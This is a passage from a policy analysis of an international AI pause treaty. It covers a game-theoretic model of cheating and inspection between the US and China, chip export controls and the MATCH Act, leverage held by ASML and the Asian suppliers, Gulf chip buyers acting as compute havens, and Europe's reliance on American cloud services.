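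Under an agreement, both countries pause, but either could secretly resume. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly resumes and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it keeps the pause while the other resumes. If inspectors detect cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. To deter the follower from cheating, inspectors must have at least a 32 per cent chance of detecting it before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the more intensive the monitoring must be. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, and under Gan's assumed monitoring costs, spending reaches that limit when catch-up takes 6.89 months.

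Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The last column shows how much better off each country is pausing than racing, after subtracting its monitoring costs.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (expected detections per month) | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
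| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the follower is no closer to the leader in capability than when the agreement began. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8; if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

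The more alike the two countries are, the less time each has to respond. In one version, the follower is still six months behind, but it has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. Its catch-up time drops from 12.0 months to 4.4, and inspectors would have to monitor it about 2.7 times as intensively (12.0 ÷ 4.4) to deter cheating. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but an agreement could begin if the price were halved.

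Without diffusion, the catch-up time at the start of a pause comes from a short formula. For a six-month lag it is

17.3 × ln(1 + 0.293 ÷ k) months

where k is the follower's research capacity as a share of the leader's. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute. Equal compute makes k equal to 1 and gives 4.4 months. A quarter of the leader's compute makes k one half and gives 8.0 months. China's stock, including smuggled chips, is about a ninth of what the five American companies own, which makes k one third and gives 10.9 months. This is only a rough guide, since those companies rent much of their compute to others and Chinese developers do learn from American models.

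Gan's results depend heavily on several assumptions. Monitoring that only just deters cheating would still miss about two in three attempts, and governments might insist on far better odds. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in his simulation a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's head start is worth much less. The payoffs and monitoring prices are invented, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last. The finding that the time left shrinks is more robust, provided compute keeps growing. A treaty that also stopped the countries from adding chips would slow or stop the shrinking.

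### An exit threat made early or late

Gan's paper is about secret cheating, whereas the United States would immediately know about an open threat to leave and could prepare to restart. His figures still suggest how the timing of a Chinese threat would matter.

At the start of the pause, leaving would lower each side's payoff by 0.64, so others would have good reason to think China was bluffing. The United States would also have about a year before China could catch up. By month 18, leaving would lower China's payoff by only 0.04, so its threat would be much easier to believe. But both countries have the same payoffs in the model, so the United States would also lose only 0.04 and, on these numbers alone, would have little reason to make concessions.

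The shorter catch-up time has the opposite effect, and it would probably matter more to a real government. A follower that gave notice in month 24 and secretly resumed work that day would catch up in 5.7 months, so with a six-month notice period it could draw level before formally leaving. The United States would have to treat the notice as the start of a race or make an offer quickly. China could increase this pressure by building up its own chip supply during the pause, since more compute shortens the catch-up time further.

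China's threat to leave could be stronger early on if the United States thought a race would be catastrophic. Gan also runs his game with the risks from the underlying scenario, in which racing from the outset carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout during the first six months, so its threat to restart would not be believable. To exploit this, China would have to convince others that it feared the race less than the United States did.

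### Whether export controls would keep China in

Supporters of export controls argue that Beijing will accept a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. They say that if Washington gave China equal access to chips before a treaty, China would have less reason to sign and better prospects if it later left. Critics reply that controls weaken as China builds its own supply and finds ways to manage with less, and that the controls make Beijing suspicious of American motives. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. When the two countries held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls.

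The figures support the claim that controls have left China short of compute. China holds perhaps 8 per cent of the world's stock, Huawei's output is tiny compared with American production, and the price of restricted servers has tripled. In Gan's model, there are 12.0 months of warning when the follower has little compute and 4.4 months when it has as much as the leader. The longer warning would make an American negotiator much more willing to sign.

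It is less clear that the shortage would make China sign. A country that is behind can see a pause as a chance to catch up or as a way of keeping it behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing tells American negotiators that it is behind and wins easier terms, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. China might therefore negotiate and ask for chips in exchange for signing.

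Export controls would keep China in the treaty only if it would lose more by leaving than it would gain. In the first section's invented numbers, leaving beats staying by 4 before counting supplies. Suppose that without foreign chips China loses 6 outside the treaty but only 3 inside it, because a cap limits what it could do with them. If Washington withholds chips in both cases, leaving adds 3 to China's losses and the threat to leave is still credible. If Washington sells chips to China only while it stays, leaving adds the full 6 and the threat becomes a bluff. Controls that apply regardless of China's conduct still help to keep it in, but less than controls that Washington would lift if China complied and restore if it left.

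Such an offer would work only if American policy became steadier. Since April 2025 Washington has stopped chip sales, resumed them, allowed better chips and then tightened its rules again. Chinese officials could doubt that compliance would keep the chips coming, and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong suggest that they already do not want to depend on American chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the critics' case in more detail, arguing that smuggling undermines enforcement, that developers increasingly improve models through better methods instead of more hardware, and that countries gain from using AI as well as from building the most capable model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals despite having less compute.

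Smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute on Epoch's median estimate, but even with those chips China had roughly a ninth as much as five American companies. There is a stronger argument that chips matter less because China can learn methods from the leader. Gan finds that cutting the speed of a follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving the diffusion of methods from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. The two cuts differ in size, but when a follower learns mainly from the leader, tightening chip controls a little further gains less time than one might expect. Still, Chinese developers say they are short of compute, and they have ordered $35 billion of inferior cards, which they would be unlikely to do if better methods had made chips unimportant.

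The critics are also probably right about the longer term. Controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a government determined to replace imports. Huawei's production is far too small to replace them in 2026, and even the optimistic target for Chinese EUV chips is 2028. Under Plan A, however, the two countries would sign in 2029 and begin their pause in 2035. By then, foreign suppliers might no longer be able to stop China's chip industry, so export controls would give China a much stronger reason to sign a treaty in the next few years than to stay in one for a decade.

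## The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as suppliers

The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have no leading AI developers, so any leverage they had in an AI treaty would come from what they supply and to whom. The Dutch case is the best evidence of how freely such a supplier can act, because the US government has been pressing the Dutch government since 2019 to limit what ASML sells to China.

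### ASML's machines in China

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers bought the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, and in 2023 the Netherlands agreed with Washington and Tokyo to control some of those too. China protested, but its chipmakers kept buying the DUV machines that the rules still allowed, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 ASML machines probably now run in China.

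The dispute has since moved from selling machines to maintaining them. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories to calibrate the equipment and replace worn parts. The United States forbids its own toolmakers to do this work in advanced Chinese factories, while the Netherlands and Japan still allow it, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them, and a ban on servicing could work faster. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months.

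ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could do the same repairs for a new employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out and usually come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company might be able to supply some of them.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

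The United States' foreign direct product rules extend American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, but only for particular combinations of product, destination and buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rules to foreign chipmaking machines containing chips or other essential components that nobody could make without American technology. A Dutch machine can therefore come under American law because it contains a Taiwanese chip made with American tools.

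The United States has exempted some partners from some of these rules. According to the consultancy Timewell (2026), the rules on chipmaking equipment exempt shipments from Japan, but the rule on advanced AI chips and the rules for some blacklisted companies do not.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill now before Congress, would remove most of this leeway. Introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and says it would close the gap between American and allied controls.

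The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text from later that month, gave allies 240 days to adopt export controls equivalent to American ones, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. American officials would list the machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot match and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and then negotiate with the allies. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's exports. For sales to the listed factories, any controlled American content would bring a foreign product under American law.

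An ally that adopted matching controls could get the American controls lifted. But if American officials found that the ally had "materially weakened" its controls, including by granting licences too easily, they would have to restore the American controls within 60 days.

On 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the part on servicing so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

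If the bill passes with the restoration clause intact, the Netherlands would have less leverage in an AI treaty. If it left the treaty and loosened its controls on China, Washington would already be legally required to replace them, which would reduce L, the harm a Dutch exit would do to the other members. But the April text expires after five years, so if it became law in December 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, before the 2035 pause in Plan A.

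### What defiance could cost

ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. Suppose the Dutch government could either obey an American demand to end those sales or let them continue and risk losing American parts. If it obeys, ASML keeps 80 per cent of its revenue. If it refuses, ASML keeps everything unless Washington cuts it off, in which case, at worst, it can no longer build machines and loses everything. With q as the chance of a cut-off, refusing pays only if

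1 − q > 0.8

so q must be below 0.2. IO+ puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 33 per cent, which would raise the threshold to 0.33. In either case, ASML would need to be fairly sure that Washington was bluffing.

American chip designers depend on factories that use ASML's machines, so cutting ASML off completely would eventually hurt Nvidia too. Washington would therefore have good reason to choose a milder punishment, such as fines or limits on particular parts. If that punishment cost ASML 30 per cent of its revenue, refusing would still be worthwhile as long as q was below about 0.67. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the MATCH Act only as far as it must, which suggests that The Hague has more room to resist than the law implies.

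Estimates of the losses to ASML also vary. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or nearly €5 billion on 2025 figures. Service revenue is usually given as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so he was probably counting lost machine sales too. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in total sales to China is at risk.

China can punish the Netherlands for complying with foreign sanctions. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey such sanctions. It could also restrict exports of raw materials to Europe. An AI treaty that required the Dutch to cut off China would expose them to the same pressure, which would lower S, the value of staying in the treaty.

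The Netherlands has less freedom to make threats than ASML's monopoly would appear to give it, partly because it relies on the United States for defence through NATO. Washington could put pressure on the Dutch government over trade or security without restricting ASML's supplies.

### What Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold

| Supplier | Main supplies | What a restrained state would gain by obtaining them |
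|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV machines, parts and servicing | Better factories over several years; repairs to existing machines much sooner |
| Japan | Nikon's DUV machines, Tokyo Electron's tools, lasers and chipmaking materials | Help in keeping existing factories running and expanding them |
| Taiwan | Finished AI processors from TSMC | More compute within months |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | More domestic AI chips within months |

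Japan's Nikon makes a DUV lithography machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, so Japan could fill part of the gap if the Netherlands stopped selling. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools, which remove material from a wafer or add it. ChinaTalk considers Chinese versions of these tools good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, although China would struggle to make enough of them quickly. Japan would therefore lose its leverage from these tools sooner than the Netherlands would lose its leverage from lithography.

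Taiwan has the largest immediate influence over the supply of AI chips, and probably the least freedom to use it. It relies on American support against China, which claims the island, so it would be reluctant to supply China with advanced chips or to withhold them from the United States. Taiwan has also been outside the United Nations since 1971, and Beijing would probably object to its joining an AI treaty as a state. Its factories might instead follow the treaty's rules through a separate arrangement with Washington, in which case Taiwan would have no treaty membership to give up.

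South Korea could help Chinese chipmakers a lot by selling them the high-bandwidth memory they are short of. But the Bureau's 2024 rule added American controls on this memory, and factories that rely on American tools would find it hard to avoid them. South Korea also still depends on American military protection, as it did when the United States stopped its plutonium plant in the 1970s. The United States would lose less if South Korea stopped supplying it than if Taiwan did, because Micron, an American company, makes the same kind of memory.

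### Leaving the treaty or dropping the controls

A supplier that stays in an AI treaty but stops enforcing its export controls would usually do more harm than one that leaves and keeps them. If the Netherlands left but still blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China, Chinese developers would have no more compute than before. If it stayed but allowed the sales, China could eventually make far more AI chips.

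Gan's formula suggests that if lax suppliers let China quadruple its compute while the leader's stayed the same, China would need about 6.3 months instead of 10.9 to catch up after the leader stopped. Taiwanese chips could provide that increase much faster than Dutch machines, which would first have to go into new factories.

A government can also stop enforcing without giving notice. It can grant more licences, inspect fewer shipments or let servicing contracts continue, all while claiming to follow the rules. The April text of the MATCH Act treats lenient licensing as a reason to restore American controls, so its drafters evidently worried about this. Other governments would probably notice a new EUV machine before long, but would find extra parts or repairs harder to detect.

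A supplier's withdrawal can itself do damage. If the treaty's inspectors counted chips at the factories, a Taiwanese or South Korean withdrawal could end their access, and the remaining members would no longer know how many chips existed or where they had gone. Inspectors would lose less if the Netherlands left, because Dutch factories make chipmaking machines rather than chips. Withdrawal would also end a supplier's legal duty to enforce the treaty, and it might encourage other suppliers to leave.

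A secret lapse in export controls is useless for bargaining, however, because the other members cannot make concessions to stop something they don't know about. A supplier that wanted compensation for lost sales would do better to warn openly that it would relax its controls. It could do so without leaving the treaty, and a threat to relax them gradually would be easier to believe than a threat to leave and end every control at once.

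A supplier could instead threaten to withhold supplies from everyone. Doing so would hurt chip companies and their customers, but it would also slow the growth of compute, which a compute cap is meant to contain. The members might offer the supplier something to avoid the economic loss, even though the cutoff would not undo the cap.

### Whether the suppliers would act together

Washington could punish one small supplier more easily than four at once. By acting together, the four governments could also keep their companies from taking over each other's lost sales, for example by preventing Nikon from selling where ASML would not. American export law can forbid a Dutch or Taiwanese company to sell something, but it cannot make the company sell to the United States. If the United States left an AI treaty and all four withheld supplies, Washington could retaliate by holding back American parts,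 but that would not get it the machines or chips it needed.

The suppliers have acted together before, mainly at Washington's request. The 2023 controls show that the Netherlands and Japan will give up some sales to China when the United States leads. But the cooperation was incomplete, because Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing machines that American companies were not allowed to service. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China provides as much as a quarter of some companies' income. A company that stops servicing while its rivals continue loses that business to them, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

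European governments have also resisted the United States together. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany had its own reasons, because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are among ASML's main suppliers. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French minister Nicolas Forissier said that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

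Senator Scott approved the bill's inclusion three days after that meeting. Lawmakers had softened the servicing ban, but toolmakers had also lobbied, and nobody has shown that European pressure caused the change. Sjoerdsma said the Americans were willing to keep talking. The ministers objected to the bill and hinted at retaliation, but in their reported statements they did not threaten to withhold ASML's machines from American customers. According to IO+, Dutch critics accuse their government of letting Washington push it around despite having Europe's strongest geopolitical leverage.

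Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did not join that European protest, and they depend more directly on American protection than most EU members do. There is no known case of all four suppliers withholding chips or chipmaking equipment from the United States. The four would be more likely to act together against China, with American support, than to punish Washington for leaving a treaty. Therefore, q is probably low for the United States in the near term, even though these suppliers could do enormous harm to its chip industry.

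If the suppliers thought an American exit had made uncontrolled AI much more likely, they might accept more punishment than they have over ASML, because they would be defending their own safety as well as their sales. But they would have to agree quickly, because American developers already have enough chips to start training larger models.

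## The Gulf states and Europe as buyers of chips and cloud capacity

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy American AI chips and install them in data centres at home. The European Union (EU) rents most of its cloud computing from American companies. Neither the Gulf states nor the EU could quickly replace what they get from the United States, but Washington could stop a rented service much faster than it could disable chips a buyer already owns.

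### American chips in the Gulf

The US government long kept large numbers of AI chips out of the Gulf because officials feared the chips would reach China. It approved the first big sales to Gulf companies in November 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so the approval covered less than a tenth of that number.

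In July 2026 the United States allowed the UAE government, G42 and G42's subsidiary Core42 to buy AI chips without a licence. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also exempts eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, for their Emirati operations. It sets no limit on quantity. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, must get a licence or apply to join the approved list. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

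Saudi purchases still depend on American approval. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, but final agreements for most are still pending, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A month later Qatar received a far larger allowance than either neighbour had in 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

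| Buyer | American approval | Who would run or use the chips |
|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | G42, which is also developing a large site with OpenAI and Oracle |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025; licences still needed | Humain's cloud customers and an unnamed American client |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | American companies (200,000) and the state company QAI (100,000) |

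American companies will therefore run or use much of the Gulf's new capacity. Stargate UAE, which G42 is developing with OpenAI and Oracle, is a one-gigawatt cluster and the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In Humain's October deal, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for the American client.

The Qatar deal regulates who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers' identities. The Commerce Department says its earlier deals in the region have similar terms. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre finds out whether its customers have Chinese owners. Exporters must resolve any gaps before shipping, according to National Law Review. Emirati buyers who are not on the approved list still need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

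### What G42 gave up

G42 had to cut its ties with China to get American chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Before the US approved the chip sales in 2025, the UAE reportedly replaced Chinese-developed systems, removed Chinese personnel and sold related holdings (Profit by Pakistan Today, *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms*, 2025). Neither government disclosed what safeguards Saudi Arabia had accepted.

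Officials in Abu Dhabi have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mostly by American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. The July rule gives G42 a reason to hurry, because its licence-free access expires on 6 April 2027 unless American officials extend it, and if it is not a US company by then, it will have to apply again.

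These concessions make an Emirati threat to leave an AI treaty harder to believe. Without Chinese equipment and staff, G42 would find it harder to change suppliers, which raises D, the loss from a cut-off. If G42, the UAE's main AI company, became American, it would still have to obey the US government even if the UAE left the treaty.

But the UAE has also made itself useful to the United States, which lowers q, the chance of a cut-off. It carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in 2026 and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials asked the White House for better chip access after the war began, and an American official said the UAE's part in the fighting had shown it was a reliable ally. Pakistan benefited from a similar calculation in the 1980s.

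Private business ties may also lower q. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denied any conflict. Any protection the UAE gets from this connection might not outlast Trump's presidency.

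A Gulf government that quarrelled with Washington over AI would have to consider the effect on its air defences as well as its chip supply. Data centres are large, fixed targets, and on 10 October 2026 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's main airport and killed at least 13 people.

### Hosting what others forbid

A Gulf state seeking concessions could threaten to leave the treaty and rent its chips to anyone who wants to train a model above the compute cap. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a country that rents out chips this way a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

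The 35,000 GB300s that G42 and Humain were each approved to buy in 2025 equal 87,500 H100s, if a GB300 is worth two and a half H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 90 days, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and describes 10²⁶ as the level at which governments were starting to apply extra scrutiny. If a treaty set its cap at 10²⁶, either company could exceed it in about five weeks with its 2025 allowance alone.

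A haven would not need its own leading developers, since it could attract them from elsewhere. Chinese companies are the obvious customers because they are short of compute. But the United States already requires a licence for data centres that rent them large amounts of compute, and The Vanguard USA reports that the United States could punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting.

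A treaty would be harder to enforce against American customers. If the United States accepted a cap that its developers disliked, they might want to train their largest models in the Gulf data centres they already used. A treaty could forbid this, but the US government would have to enforce the ban against its own companies. If it chose not to, it would have no reason to cut off the Gulf host's chips, and the host could leave the treaty at little risk.

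The host government could also seize an American-run data centre, since it controls the land and the power supply. The chips would keep working unless they had a built-in remote shut-off, but the host would lose the American engineers, spare parts and software support. It would probably get no more American chips and much less foreign investment. A government might accept these losses for one large training run that it thought decisive, but they would make it hard to run a cloud business, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE say they want to do.

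### Turning to China

A Gulf government could instead threaten to buy Chinese chips. Humain's plan for 400,000 chips over four years averages 100,000 a year. On the estimate cited earlier, Huawei's entire output for 2026 is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, so Humain alone would need at least 60 per cent of it.

Chinese chips are also much weaker, so a Gulf data centre would need five to eight of them to replace each of Nvidia's best, along with the space and electricity to run them. Saudi Arabia has plenty of land and cheap energy, so it could manage this better than most countries, but only if China had the chips to sell.

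Beijing might still spare a few thousand chips for political reasons. That could be enough to run government services, and it would worry American officials who want other countries to use American technology. But so few chips would do little for a state that wanted to train models above a cap. The threat to switch suppliers is weak and will probably stay so until China can meet more of its own demand.

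### Whether suppliers could starve a compute haven

Belfield proposes that chip suppliers deny advanced chips to any country that tries to become a haven. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would set safety and security standards for training the most capable models and check whether states met them. Members of a linked Secure Chips Agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy them again.

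He gives two main reasons to expect this to work. Advanced chips go out of date within months or years, so a country cannot stay competitive by stockpiling them. The companies that dominate the supply chain are also based in a few allied countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). Those governments would have little reason to supply a haven because they would not want it to undercut their safety rules and companies.

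The first reason is weaker under a compute cap. Belfield assumes that regulated developers keep training larger models, so a haven with old chips falls behind. If a treaty capped everyone else's training compute, a haven would only need enough chips to exceed the cap, and chips bought years earlier might be enough. Qatar's 300,000 chips would remain useful for this well after 2028. Suppliers would have to act before a country had built up its stock, when it might still be complying with the treaty.

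The second reason assumes that the suppliers stay united. Any one of them could be tempted to sell, because it would keep the whole profit but share the harm with everyone else. Suppose a sale earns the seller 2 and does 5 worth of harm, spread evenly across the five countries. The seller bears only 1 of that harm, so it gains 1 overall, while the group loses 3.

The supply chain limits this temptation. A haven that wants Nvidia chips needs an American design, a Taiwanese factory and high-bandwidth memory, so one determined government that controls an irreplaceable step can block the sale even if the others would allow it. The United States can do this most easily, and it can also apply its export law to foreign factories. Belfield's scheme could therefore survive a Dutch or Japanese defection for some time, but probably not an American one. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States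 for their defence and could hardly refuse to make chips that it wanted to sell.

Unity among the chipmaking countries would also not be enough if other buyers resold or rented out their chips. The November 2026 rule addresses part of this problem by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips would leak to China. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. If a rule against compute havens had the same exclusion, American companies could keep supplying their own data centres in those havens.

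Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would encourage smuggling, training methods that need less compute and efforts to make chips elsewhere. He also expects complaints that, like the NPT, it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that "could chafe" if they lost access. Two years later, the United States has shown that Gulf governments will accept demanding conditions in return for chips. The conditions it has made public concern security and access by China. None requires a Gulf state to regulate the safety of model training, so a treaty would have to add that requirement to deals already under way.

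### Europe's rented servers

The United States could exploit Europe's dependence more quickly than that of the Gulf states. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European providers held 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. These figures show how heavily European companies and governments rely on American-controlled systems for their ordinary work. They cover all cloud services, from storage to AI, so they don't measure Europe's share of the computing used to train models.

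Cloud customers reach their computers through accounts that the provider can suspend remotely, even if the servers are in Frankfurt or Dublin. An American order to the provider therefore takes effect almost immediately. A European company that ran its own chips could keep using them and would have months or years to adapt.

Large data centres in Europe give less protection than their location suggests if an American company operates them. European governments could take them over in an emergency, but they would need staff who could run the provider's software, and some customers' systems might fail in the meantime.

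### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

US sanctions can affect institutions in Europe. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague over its investigations of the United States and Israel, and his administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

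Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, since the official could lose his email while the court kept its service. Microsoft's wording left open who had decided to disconnect him.

The episode is good evidence that sanctions can interrupt a service that a European institution uses, even when the provider wants to keep the customer. People often describe it as an American company switching off an international court, but that did not happen. Individual judges lost more than the court did. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom Washington sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts.

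The court decided not to rely on Microsoft's assurances. By late October 2025 it was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German government-owned company. Changing email and word processing is much easier than moving AI models and large databases, so other institutions that had to move those would need more time.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to store backup copies of its software in Switzerland. A lawsuit might delay a cut-off, but Microsoft, as an American company, would have to comply if it lost. The promise lowers q somewhat for European customers but does not remove the source of the risk.

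### How much capacity Europe would add

The EU plans several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In January 2026 its governments changed the rules of EuroHPC, their joint supercomputing body, so it could support them. The European Commission has proposed four or five sites and a €20 billion fund. Together the sites would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, more than Qatar's allowance through 2028. If each chip matched a B300, the chips would equal 1 million to 1.25 million H100s, or about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share would be smaller by the time the sites opened, because the world's stock is growing quickly.

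The Commission also wants the EU to at least triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and its Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to help. The target covers all data centres in the EU, so American companies could build much of the new capacity, and Europe would not necessarily control more computing as a result.

The gigafactories would make a sudden cut-off less damaging because Europeans would own the chips. In the terms used earlier, they would spread D over several years, which might give a European government enough time to negotiate or find other suppliers. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers, because it has no maker of AI chips that can compete with Nvidia. The EU's first Chips Act, from 2023, set a target of 20 per cent of world chip production of all kinds by 2030, but the EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected only 11.7 per cent.

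### Access to the European market

Europe would gain little by leaving an AI treaty to train larger models, since its developers trail the American and Chinese leaders. Its leverage would come from its market of about 450 million people. As a member, the EU could bar models trained above the compute cap from that market. If it left, developers that broke the cap could sell there, which would increase the reward for cheating.

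The same power could help keep other states in the treaty. If the United States left, the EU could bar models trained above the cap, whoever made them and wherever the chips were. It already has some of the legal tools. Under its AI Act, it can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A 2023 law against economic coercion lets it restrict foreign companies' services and their access to public contracts, if a weighted majority of its governments agrees.

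The European cloud market is large enough to matter to American companies. Synergy put it at about €61 billion in 2024, so their 70 per cent share was worth around €43 billion. But banning American cloud services would disrupt the European hospitals, banks and ministries that rely on them. Banning particular AI models instead would do the EU less harm. Washington might accept the lost sales from either ban.

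Restricting access to the European market also takes time, because regulators must investigate and write decisions, companies can appeal, and 27 governments may disagree. An American cut-off of cloud services would hurt Europe within hours. If both sides escalated a dispute, Europe would suffer first and might have to give way before its own measures took effect. It could reduce that risk by keeping essential services on European-owned computers before any dispute began.

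Belfield describes a more ambitious form of leverage, in which allies that the United States shut out of a joint project to build advanced AI might start their own. He notes that the Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. The allies could combine this with the Dutch and East Asian chip supply chain, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these resources from the American project would slow it relative to China's, which would give the United States a reason to include the allies.

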